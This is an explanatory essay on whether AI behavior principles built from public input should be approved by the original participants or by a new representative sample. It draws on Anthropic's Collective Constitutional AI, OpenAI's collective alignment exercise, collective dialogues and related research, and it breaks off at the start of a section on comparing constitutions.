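# Who should approve AI behavior principles drawn from public input: the original participants or a new representative sample

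## How public input becomes draft principles, and two ways to check the draft

AI behavior principles are written rules for how an AI system should act, such as which requests it should refuse and how frankly it should answer the rest. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes its rules as a constitution, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. Company staff write most of the text, but since 2023 both companies have also sought the public's views on the rules. Somebody then has to turn a thousand people's comments and votes into a document that a developer can use.

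That job produces a set of draft principles. Before adopting them, the developer can take the draft back to the original participants, whose statements, votes or rankings went into it. Or it can show the draft to a new sample of people who contributed nothing to it, and whose mix of age, gender, race and similar traits matches the target population's. The two groups may well disagree about the same clause, and the developer then has to decide whose approval counts.

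Small changes of wording matter here because training can use the wording directly. In Constitutional AI, the method behind Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a grader model decides which of two responses to a prompt is more consistent with a given principle, and those decisions shape the model being trained. The wording of OpenAI's Model Spec affects training less directly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document an interface rather than an implementation, and says that staff train models toward it and evaluate models against it but write it mainly for human readers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's current constitution.

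### One statement's route to a clause

Anthropic's 2023 experiment is old for this field, but its organizers documented nearly every editing decision, so a reader can trace a single statement through the process. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. One statement read, "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately."

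The organizers shaped the conversation before participants submitted any statements. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in the pilots had sent in confused or irrelevant text. They supplied 21 seed statements as examples and required each person to vote on 30 statements before adding one, or on every available statement if there were fewer. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which the Collective Intelligence Project's moderators reduced to 275.

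Most of the material the moderators discarded was duplicate, irrelevant or unintelligible, but moderation could still alter or remove a view that somebody held. The moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. They rewrote "Never sexually harass" as "The AI should never sexually harass users", which reads better but is narrower, because the original also covered people other than users.

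Participants then voted to agree, disagree or pass. They cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, so on average a person voted on no more than an eighth of the surviving list. A vote also doesn't show how the voter interpreted the sentence. One person may take "immediately" to mean the first line of every conversation, while another may only want a straight answer when a user asks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that people can agree on a high-level principle but disagree on how a model should carry it out.

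To select statements, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, A and B, by their voting patterns. The score for a statement *s* is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates penalizes a statement that one group dislikes, however popular it is with the other. The effective cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 percent agreement in both groups, or with 95 percent in one and 76 percent in the other. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the 95 highest-scoring public statements. The cut-off therefore depended on the length of the company's document, not on a view about how much consensus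 a rule needs, and a longer document would have let in more public statements.

Selection also affects the meaning of the draft by leaving statements out. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached consensus across the groups, so both were left out, and the finished constitution takes no side on the question. More generally, the team included each principle independently of the others and left any trade-offs between them to the model.

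After the statement about self-identification passed, three editors separately combined it with two similar ones, then settled their differences by consensus. Their merged sentence kept "always" and "immediately" and added that the AI should not try to deceive in any way, but it dropped another participant's demand that the AI should always *know* it is an AI. Merging can also introduce new content. The public statements on discrimination included "AI should not encourage racism", and the combined principle is to prefer the response that "least encourages racism or sexism". Few people would object to the extra words, but none of the three statements that Anthropic lists as the sources mentioned encouraging sexism. A language model can do this kind of summarizing much faster than three people can, but it can lose or add points in the same way.

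The biggest change came at the last edit. Constitutional AI needed instructions that compare responses, so the researchers rewrote every statement to fit the form "Choose the response that…". The participant's statement became number 54 of the 75 clauses in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), which favors the answer that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" and avoids deception. The edit removed "always" and "immediately" and turned an absolute duty into a comparison. If both candidate responses hide the fact that a machine wrote them, the grader must still prefer one, whereas both would fail under the participant's sentence. The harassment rule changed even more. Its final version favors the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", so a ban on conduct now depends on how users perceive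 it.

Anthropic considered a template that quoted each public statement unaltered inside a standard instruction, but decided against it because the format differed from the style of constitution that it knew would work in training. Huang and colleagues list the choice of threshold, the merging and the rewording as threats to the claim that the principles validly represent the public's preferences.

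A company that plans to adopt the rules then reviews them itself. OpenAI says that any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and that a broad set of staff from different functions approves the final text. Lawyers and safety staff may have good reasons to narrow or drop a clause, but their edits take the text another step away from what participants wrote.

The published method for the 2023 experiment includes no vote on the finished clauses between rewording and training. The team tested the resulting model and found that it matched a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution in language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard benchmark. These results describe the model's behavior and don't show whether the 1,002 participants would recognize clause 54 or whether other Americans would want it. Even so, *Democratic Preference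 Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses the 75 clauses as its measure of the values of a representative American public.

### Fidelity and acceptability

In ratification, the original participants approve the draft. An independent test measures support for the draft in a new sample. Either check can follow any method of gathering public input. One such method is the collective dialogue, an online exchange in which many people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers.

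Ratification is suited to checking fidelity, which is how accurately the draft states what the original participants meant. Only the person who wrote "immediately" knows how much depended on that word, and a stranger reading clause 54 cannot tell that it is missing. The independent test is suited to measuring how much people who did not contribute to the draft support it, or its acceptability. The original participants cannot settle this alone, because many other people use the system that the rules will govern.

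The two checks can give different answers. Suppose that participants in a consultation discuss online crime and conclude, by a large majority, that a chatbot should inform on criminals. The editors write: "The assistant should alert the police whenever a user describes a serious crime." The participants read the clause and confirm that it says what they meant. A new sample then rejects it by two to one, because its members think of novelists, victims looking for advice and people who want to talk to a lawyer first. The clause is faithful to the participants' view but unacceptable to the new sample. This can happen without any cheating, since the participants may have been unusual people, or their discussion may have led them to a view that others don't share.

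Suppose the participants want the chatbot to refuse all questions about doses of medicine and send the user to a pharmacist. An editor, or a language model asked for a short summary, writes, "The assistant should give careful and accurate information about medicines." Nine in ten of the new sample approve, so the clause is acceptable to them. But the participants can see that it is unfaithful to their input, because it permits the answers they asked the developer to forbid.

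Of the two failures, the medicines clause seems harder to catch, because people who did not take part in the original process are more likely to approve vague wording. Clause 74 of the 2023 public constitution reads "Choose the response that is most acceptable." A new sample would probably approve it, but it is unclear what the developer would learn from that approval.

Ratification has a weakness even as a test of fidelity. A participant asked "Do you approve of this clause?" may say yes to the medicines rule because it sounds sensible, without comparing it with what the group asked for. To test fidelity, a developer has to ask whether the clause matches the group's original statements, and should show those statements next to the draft. Ratification also overstates approval through a selection effect, because the statements were chosen for their high scores among the same people who now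 judge the draft.

Participants' views may also change before they check the draft. OpenAI awarded grants to ten teams in 2023 to try out democratic methods for setting AI rules. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the teams found that public views changed often. A participant who rejects a clause months later may have changed their mind, so the draft could still be an accurate record of what they once thought. One team partly addressed this problem with a chatbot that presented scenarios to participants and produced "value cards", which they could review and evaluate. That tests the record of one person's views before anyone merges it with other people's.

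### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

Before its largest published attempt to feed public input into the Model Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It conceded in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives, although early findings had already informed some changes. OpenAI published the full exercise in August as *Collective alignment* (2025).

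About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behavior is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec or write rules for it.

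OpenAI compared these rankings with its existing rules by building a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four responses as the Spec would require. People agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

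If the 80 percent figure counts pairs of responses, guessing alone would reach 50 percent. OpenAI also warns that the ranker had earlier been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the ranker had learned about people in general rather than from the document. Agreeing on which of four answers is best is also different from approving a written rule.

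OpenAI then derived proposed changes using two methods. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed amendments to the Spec and tested them with the ranker, and those that brought the ranker closer to the participants' rankings were kept. In the other, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted changes, and a reasoning model judged whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The human method was slower but found things the automated one missed, such as a wish among participants for the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

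Both routes include a check, but each uses a model in place of the participants. The ranker can show that an amendment would predict people's choices better, but two quite different rules can predict the same choices on a limited set of prompts. The participants' explanations are closer to what they meant, but they concern particular responses, and OpenAI admits that deciding whether they support a general rule "is not an exact science." OpenAI says the ground truth would require "going back to ask humans directly about the proposed change" and about its effects on the model's behavior. It lists as a limitation that it did not validate the final proposals directly with participants, so its interpretation may not perfectly match their intent. The published account also includes no test of the final proposals on new people.

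Staff also reviewed the proposals internally, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and risks that individual rankings do not capture, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. Because of this review, the timing of any future ratification matters. Participants who see a proposal before the review may approve wording that the company later changes. If they see it afterwards, they are judging both the company's policy decisions and the accuracy of the summary, and a yes-or-no answer will not separate the two.

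No account of a second round had surfaced by early November 2026, though unpublished work may exist. In March 2026 OpenAI named collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in, but described no new exercise. On October 29 it released a substantial revision of its Model Spec, which reorganizes the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company invited the public to comment on those values and the trade-offs between them. An open invitation may well produce useful objections, but respondents choose themselves, and their comments cannot show whether the 2025 participants recognize their views in the text or how much support the text would have in a balanced sample.

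## The case for asking the people who gave the input

OpenAI could still ask the thousand or so people whose rankings prompted its 2025 proposals to ratify them. Those people know what they meant, so OpenAI could ask them whether each clause says it. They have already spent time on the subject, so it could also ask whether each clause is a good rule, now that they have heard the alternatives. Finally, the company will present any resulting rule as drawn from their views, so it could ask their permission to publish the rule as theirs.

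### Whether the draft says what people meant

Qualitative researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When they reduce hundreds of pages of interviews to a few themes, their own beliefs can influence the result at any point. One remedy is member checking, in which researchers show their records or findings to the people they studied and ask whether these are accurate. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba recommended the practice in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985) and called it the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility" (quoted in Lane and Bourdo, *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*, 2026).

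The simplest way to check with participants is to send them the transcripts of their own interviews. This can catch errors in the transcripts, but it can't show whether the later analysis is any good. *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) also describes second interviews, focus groups and returning findings from the whole sample to participants. The last of these is the closest to asking participants to approve draft principles, because the principles also combine many people's views.

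Birt and colleagues used this last form in a study of 63 people newly diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer. Researchers had interviewed them about how they noticed a change in their skin and decided to seek help. Several months later, the team prepared a four-page report of the combined findings for participants, with quotations and space for comments. The team asked them whether the results matched their experience, then searched the replies for anything that confirmed or contradicted the analysis.

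Participants may not object even when they should. Birt and colleagues cite Sue Estroff's suggestion that patients may accept a researcher's account the way they accept a doctor's decision about treatment. Researchers may also prefer not to hear objections. Lane, who spent nine months observing an elementary school, admits that when he sends people his account he secretly hopes they won't read it. Bourdo, the school's principal, read it, corrected some minor errors and agreed that the findings were accurate, although they included her teachers' complaints about her leadership. Her approval is stronger evidence of accuracy than a ticked box, because she read closely enough to find mistakes and had reason to dislike parts of the text. A developer could measure deference by slipping in a clause that misstates the input and counting how many participants notice.

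Another criticism applies when participants review results pooled from many people. Birt and colleagues warn that participants who cannot find their own experience in these results may feel isolated and unheard. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* adds that participants are often poorly prepared to judge findings that researchers have anonymized, aggregated and taken out of context.

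A summary can be accurate even if some participants don't recognize themselves in it, though. Anthropic's 2023 experiment did not require unanimity, so an accurate draft was bound to contain clauses that some participants had voted against. If the developer asks those people "Is this what you think?", they will correctly answer no. The developer would do better to ask the people who supported the underlying statements whether the clause preserves what they supported.

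Some methodologists would give participants much less say. Lane and Bourdo cite Janice Morse, who wrote in 2015 that disagreement with participants puts a researcher in an awkward position, and that the researcher's background in theory must take precedence over the participant's judgment of the analysis. That is reasonable when a sociologist explains people's behavior by causes they hadn't noticed, but it is a weak reason to overrule participants about draft principles, because the editors claim only to have written down what the participants want. A company may have good policy reasons to reject what participants want, but those reasons don't show that it understood them.

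The people who check whether a draft is faithful to the input also need to be the people who gave it. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* (Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily newcomers can get mixed in. In a project in Pù Mát National Park, Vietnam, the researchers studied the hardships that push local people toward illegal activity, then presented their findings to 88 people, 52 of whom had not taken part before. In one village, all ten were new. They could judge whether the list of hardships fitted their own village, but they couldn't know whether the researchers had understood what their neighbors said the year before. At most 36 of the 109 people from the earlier phases came back for the checking sessions.

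### A popular clause that reverses its source

Suppose 400 parents take part in a consultation on how a chatbot should treat teenagers. They submit short statements and vote on them, and the statement with the widest support is "The AI should never come between a child and their parents." Its supporters mean that the chatbot shouldn't keep a child's secrets from their parents. If a 14-year-old tells the chatbot that she has been cutting herself, for example, they want it to alert her parents.

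The editor wasn't part of the conversation and takes the sentence as a warning against meddling, so the draft clause reads, "The assistant should stay out of family matters and keep a child's confidences."

The developer shows this clause to a new sample of 1,000 adults, and 90 percent approve, with little difference between parents and everyone else. Respondents approve because they imagine a chatbot telling a boy's mother about his crush. The developer also asks an outside auditor to compare the clause with the original statement. The auditor finds nothing wrong, because staying out of family matters is a natural reading of not coming between a child and their parents. The clause has passed both checks, but it would make the chatbot keep the secrets that the contributors wanted it to pass on.

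The contributors will see the problem at once if the developer describes the 14-year-old and what the chatbot would do under the clause. They might miss it if they only read the wording, since the auditor saw nothing wrong there. Contributors who are asked to ratify a clause therefore need to see test cases as well as its wording.

The 400 parents may also never have agreed. Half of them may have been thinking of secrets and the other half of meddling, and the person who typed the sentence can't decide what the others meant by voting for it. If so, the sentence got high support because it was ambiguous, and no single clause can be faithful to all of them. The developer needs to know that too, and can't learn it from vote totals alone.

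*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over wording that arose in 2024 during online dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One of the top things Israeli Jewish participants said they would not accept from the other side was justification of the October 7 attack. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results, some feared that this line would also forbid people to explain why the attack had happened. After discussing it, the group agreed that the line ruled out claiming that the attack was morally right but allowed an account of its causes. Someone who had not been involved could have approved the original sentence under either reading.

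### What participants learn by taking part

The original participants have often already heard some of the best objections to a clause, which people seeing it for the first time may not have thought of. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, participants voted on one another's statements. In the peacebuilders' live dialogues, participants saw a selection of other answers after each question, and how many people agreed with their own.

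Research on Moral Graph Elicitation provides figures on both this kind of learning and fidelity. The method comes from the team that built the "value cards" chatbot with support from OpenAI's grant program. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested it with 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and the third was about what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

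A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what should matter in the answer. It turned the conversation into a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things a person pays attention to when acting on the value. When two people's cards seemed to express the same value, the system merged them and showed the later participant the existing card. The team later checked these merged cards with participants, and 95 percent felt that theirs represented them well. This is close to a pure test of fidelity, because participants were judging whether a card that also stood for someone else reflected what they had said.

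Participants then read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. They saw both cards and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the team recorded one value as wiser than the other for that kind of situation. The finished moral graph contained 85 values and 100 of these links between them. Afterwards, 70.3 percent of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 percent had gained respect for the other participants.

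There are signs that some of this learning was useful. In 60 of the conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose toward the top of the graph as more participants' judgments came in. The team ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages that passes votes along, so if A beats B and D beats A, D also gains from the vote for A. "Informed Autonomy" slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Participants without the experience seem to have recognized the merit of a view held by people who had it, though the result concerns one value on one question.

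The stories are also a weakness. The team designed them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and acknowledges that a convincing story might sway people. Some participants may have learned from one another, and others from GPT-4's best case for one side. The median participant finished the process in 15 minutes, which left little time to learn.

How much prior learning should count depends on the process. Participants who spent several days questioning experts would have a strong claim to have considered a rule properly. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, as the company described it, participants were not exposed to one another's reasons. If they returned to approve a rule, they would know what they had meant but have little advantage over newcomers in judging whether the rule was wise. Longer involvement also gives people more time to become attached to their own work.

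At the end of their study, Klingefjord and colleagues showed each participant their own card beside two neighbors from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and asked whether their card had ended up in a fair position. Eighty-nine percent said it had. The paper's abstract reports that 89 percent found the final moral graph fair, which overstates the result because each person judged the position of only one card among 85. An appendix instead reports that 89 percent of people with a "less wise" card endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, which is a different claim because someone can accept that their view lost fairly and still prefer it.

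The difference matters for one participant, whose opening message the team's language model rated as the most ideological on the abortion question. She wrote that the girl should not have the abortion, because life is sacred and it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college and said she would have had an abortion. She said her faith had matured since then. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users follow their religious beliefs. The winning card in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasized personal conscience and the user's own relationship with their faith.

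Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a success because the interview led from a slogan to a value that other people could share. A critic could reply that two steps had turned a prohibition into advice to follow one's conscience. Many people in a new sample might well like the final card, but their approval would not settle this disagreement. The woman could settle it if somebody showed her the card next to her first message and asked whether the card still expressed what she meant.

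### Whose name is on the rule

The remaining argument for ratification is about authority more than knowledge. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people subject to laws ought to be their author. He thought citizens remain free when they obey a law they have given themselves, but not when they obey someone else's. He took this literally, holding that a law is void unless the people have ratified it in person.

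Jürgen Habermas adapted the idea to large modern states in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He argued that the people a law addresses must be able to see themselves as its authors. He considered a norm valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Citizens need a real chance to take part in the public debate and democratic procedures behind each law, but they don't all have to write it or vote on it.

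Neither philosopher offers much support for giving a few hundred contributors the final say over rules that affect millions of people. Both assign authorship to everyone who must live under the law, so a user who took no part in the consultation doesn't become an author of clause 54 when a contributor approves it. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a related objection to minipublics, small groups of citizens who study a question on behalf of everyone else.

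The contributors have a narrower claim over what other people say in their name. A developer that publishes a "public constitution" is making a statement about the people who supplied its contents, and they are entitled to object if it is false. They are in a similar position to a witness, who can insist on corrections before signing a police statement but doesn't decide the verdict.

This claim was especially strong in the peacebuilders' dialogue, because it was meant to produce joint statements by the participants. The Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organizations, ran the dialogue with a technical team from April to July 2024. About 100 people took part in separate rounds for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Around 120 joined the final round, which brought the three groups together.

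Each participant voted on only a sample of the others' answers, and software predicted the remaining votes. The team selected answers with high predicted support across the groups, and GPT-4 combined them into short statements. Language experts compared the statements with the original answers, and representatives of all sides reviewed them. Konya and colleagues recognized that both the AI and the experts could have introduced enough error or bias to undermine any claim that the statements were common ground, so they held a final vote in which each participant voted on every statement.

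Participants saw the finished statements and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, then ranked the statements in order of agreement. The team reported bridging support, which is the lowest level of support found in any of the chosen groups. For a statement *s* and the three groups in the dialogue:

Bridging support(*s*) = the smallest of P(agree | group 1, *s*), P(agree | group 2, *s*) and P(agree | group 3, *s*)

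A statement's bridging support is the lowest level of agreement among the three groups, regardless of their size, so a statement with 98, 95 and 84 percent agreement would have bridging support of 84 percent. Five demands to world leaders received between 90 and 94 percent on this measure. Five messages to residents of the region ranged from 84 percent, for ending the occupation and the expansion of settlements, to 96 percent, for recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination. Konya and colleagues do not separately report how many people cast the final votes.

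At least nine in ten people in every group agreed with each of the five demands, but the rankings showed which demands mattered most to them. The team gave a statement one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on, then averaged the results so that each group had equal weight. The demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages scored 0.88 out of a possible 1, and none of the other four scored above 0.33. A summary that treated all five as equally important would have misrepresented what the participants cared about.

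The final vote measured whether participants agreed with the statements, not whether the statements accurately reflected the earlier answers. A participant could strongly agree with a demand that she had never raised and that GPT-4 had worded badly. Agreement was still the right thing to measure for this project, because the alliance put the demands into a letter that began "We write as a united body of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders", and nobody else could approve a sentence like that for them.

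Unlike an agreement that binds only the people who signed it, AI principles also govern conversations with people who never agreed to them. If most contributors reject a clause, a developer may still have a sound safety reason to adopt it, but should then publish it as its own rule. It could also publish the contributors' vote on each clause and mark every change it made after the vote.

Konya and colleagues caution that the views of the peacebuilders, who had chosen to take part, do not represent those of the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations. For future dialogues, they suggest recruiting a diverse group for the online discussion, then taking the final vote to representative samples by telephone and in person, including people in rural communities and refugee camps. That would show how much the public supported the demands, but any letter written in the peacebuilders' name would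 still need their approval.

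## The case for asking a new representative sample

The peacebuilders' letter represented only the people who approved it, but a chatbot's rules affect all of its users. If 1,000 people help write the rules for a chatbot with 100 million users, only one user in 100,000 has contributed. Even if all 1,000 approved the draft, the developer would have no direct evidence of what the other users think, whereas asking a new representative sample would provide some.

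People in a new sample also have no stake in the draft, because they haven't argued for any of its clauses or been told that the text is theirs. A draft can suit the people who shaped it and few others. Machine-learning researchers guard against a similar problem by testing a model on examples kept out of its training, since a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything that carries over to new ones.

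The new sample can also be better balanced than the drafting group. Anthropic screened its 2023 participants for recent interest in generative AI, and OpenAI's 2025 participants all had to read English. These were sensible requirements for getting usable input, but they made the participants less typical of the public. Reading a draft and voting on it takes less preparation than helping to write one, so a developer can recruit from a much wider pool.

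It can also be larger. If chance alone picks *n* people and a share *p* of them approves, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With approval at 75 percent, the margin of error is 5.4 percentage points for a sample of 250 people and 2.7 points for 1,000. A drafting group is harder to enlarge than an approval sample, because every new member may add statements that the others have to read. Anthropic's participants already voted on no more than an eighth of the list of statements.

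A developer can recruit a new sample whenever the text changes, whereas the original participants drop out over time, as most did in the Vietnamese park study. New people are also fairly easy to find. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes a program of regular international consultations on AI, with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. A new sample can also judge a rule regardless of who wrote it. When company staff add a rule of their own, as OpenAI's staff can, there are no original participants to ratify it, but members of the public can still say whether they would accept it.

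### Two dialogues to write the policy and a third to judge it

Andrew Konya, first author on the peacebuilders' study, had already tried this kind of test on rules for AI. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that his team built in three months as part of OpenAI's grant program. They ran it three times, on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. The dialogues took place on Remesh, a platform run by Konya's employer. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers find people for paid surveys, and balanced each group against the US census.

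Each run began with a dialogue among 250 or 300 people. After a short lesson on AI assistants and the topic, they answered open questions and voted on one another's answers, as the peacebuilders later did. GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest bridging support into policy clauses.

GPT-4 also helped to score how well the participants' answers justified each clause. The score was the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how strongly the closest answer implied the clause, and that answer's bridging support. For example, one participant wrote that the AI should prioritize reputable medical sources if a user clearly intended to make a health decision. In GPT-4's clause, the AI should link to reputable sources and peer-reviewed studies, with no condition about the user's intentions. GPT-4 rated the implication at 0.8, and the answer's bridging support was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48.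 A run typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the organizers chose 7 to 15.

Experts then revised the policy. The organizers found them through their own contacts, and they included doctors, AI policy specialists and United Nations staff. The first medical draft referred to "trusted sources" without defining the term. Doctors suggested ranking sources from medical societies' guidelines at the top to individual doctors' opinions at the bottom, and the organizers added this ranking as a separate clause.

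A second group of 250 or 300 people studied the revised policy, rated its sections, raised concerns, and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The organizers edited the policy in response and compiled the most widely shared reasons into a citizens' statement, a short text that sets out both sides for other people to read before they vote.

By this point GPT-4, the organizers, the experts and a second public group had all affected the wording, so the votes from the first dialogue could not count as support for the final policy. The organizers recruited 1,000 people for a third dialogue. They taught this group about AI assistants and the topic, explained how the policy had been developed, and showed them the final version with the citizens' statement. Participants then said whether they supported each clause and the policy as a whole.

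| Topic | Size of first and second dialogues | Size of third dialogue | Support for whole policy | Support for least popular clause | Recruitment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 250 each | 1,000 | 75% | 63% | $12,000 |
| Wars and conflicts | 300 each | 1,000 | 81% | 76% | $9,651 |
| Vaccines | 300 each | 1,000 | 78% | 64% | $9,544 |

Each run took about two weeks. The costs cover recruiting participants for all three dialogues but not the organizers' time. Across the three policies, support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 percent. Support for each whole policy was at least 70 percent in every demographic group the team reported. However, the sample was more enthusiastic about AI than Americans in general, and support rose after people had gone through the clauses one by one.

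A developer could learn more from support for individual clauses than from support for whole policies. Under the least popular medical clause, the AI would not diagnose or recommend treatment in response to general inquiries, but would offer a range of scientific information instead. Three-quarters of the sample supported the medical policy as a whole, but 63 percent supported that clause. The doctors' ranking of sources was the second least popular, with 64 percent support. Asking the original participants to ratify the ranking would have been odd, since it came from experts rather than from their dialogue. The third group could judge it like any other clause.

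Majority support doesn't protect a minority from an unfair rule. The team had GPT-4 compare every clause with the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts but classified 73 to 87 percent of the pairs as unrelated, so most of the comparisons gave no evidence about whether a clause was fair.

The third group also showed no sign of resenting a text others had written. At the end of each dialogue, participants said whether they would trust the process to produce a policy that reflected informed public consensus. Across the three topics, 69 percent agreed in the first dialogues, 76 percent in the second and 82 percent in the third. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first groups had no policy in front of them when they answered.

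Konya and colleagues do not say whether people from the first two dialogues could join the third. They add the three groups together to reach totals of 1,500 or 1,600 participants, which suggests that no one was in more than one group. A small overlap would make little difference. If 100 of the 1,000 people who judged the medical policy had helped to write it, and all 100 approved, support among the other 900 would be 72 percent, compared with 75 percent overall. Still, a developer that wants to call its test independent should exclude earlier participants and say so.

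### When newcomers feel represented

A new sample can also answer questions that seem to measure approval but measure something else. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted to reduce many people's opinions to a short list of statements that represented all of them fairly. The paper's current version reports an August 2024 survey on abortion policy rather than AI.

The team recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, balanced by gender and 2020 vote. Participants explained their views, taking a median of 26 minutes, and rated five example statements. GPT-4o then wrote statements that groups of these people might agree with and predicted how each person would rate them. The procedure looked for a statement that would suit 20 people as well as possible, set those 20 aside, and repeated the search among the rest until it had five statements.

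The 100 contributors never saw the finished statements. In the team's test on the example statements, GPT-4o's predictions were off by almost one point on average on a seven-point scale, so the team could not use the predictions alone to establish that the list worked. It recruited 100 new people, balanced in the same way as the contributors, and asked them how well each statement captured their view, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

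Next, the team assigned the new participants to the five statements, exactly 20 to each, in the arrangement that gave the highest average rating of people's assigned statements. That average was 5.31. Fifty-four people had rated their assigned statement "exceptionally" and 30 "excellently", which add up to the 84 out of 100 reported in the paper's abstract. Only one person had rated theirs below "well".

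The limit of 20 people per statement makes the list reflect how common each view is. *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up paper by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each side would give everybody something to agree with but suggest that the two sides were equally large. If each statement has to represent the same number of people, the majority gets more statements.

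None of this measures consent. Suppose 100 people belong to five groups of 20. Each group loves a different one of five statements, which it rates 6, and detests the other four, which it rates 0. After the matching, all 100 people are "exceptionally" represented, even though each statement has 80 people who reject it and the average rating is 1.2.

The real results were less extreme, but they show the same gap. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship. The new participants also rated five comparison statements that GPT-4o had written in a single step. The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74. A person can think the pro-life statement describes her view perfectly and still be appalled at the thought of any of the pro-choice statements becoming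 law.

The comparison list did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories. To distinguish the two lists, Fish and colleagues looked for groups that a list had neglected. A group counted as neglected if it made up at least a fifth of the sample, or 20 people, and all its members would rate the same statement at or above a certain level but rated their assigned statements below it. The largest group that met the rating condition had five people for the team's own list and nine for the comparison list. This doesn't prove that either list was fair, because the team could check only the statements that people had rated.

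For AI principles, a list like this would be most useful before anyone writes the draft. It could have kept the rival statements on the common good and individual liberty that Anthropic's public constitution left out, and shown roughly how many people each one represented. The developer would still have to choose between them, and could not tell which choice the public would accept from the fact that 84 out of 100 people were well represented.

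Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia call the method's first implementation largely a proof of concept, though they also credit it with a pilot on chatbot personalization involving hundreds of people. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the finished list alongside one another's statements. They would adopt the list only if none of those statements reveals a neglected group. This would bring the original participants back even after a good result with new ones.

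### Choosing between two constitutions

People in a new sample can also compare one set of principles with another. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used this approach in January to find out whether people's stated reasons lead to better principles than their choices alone.

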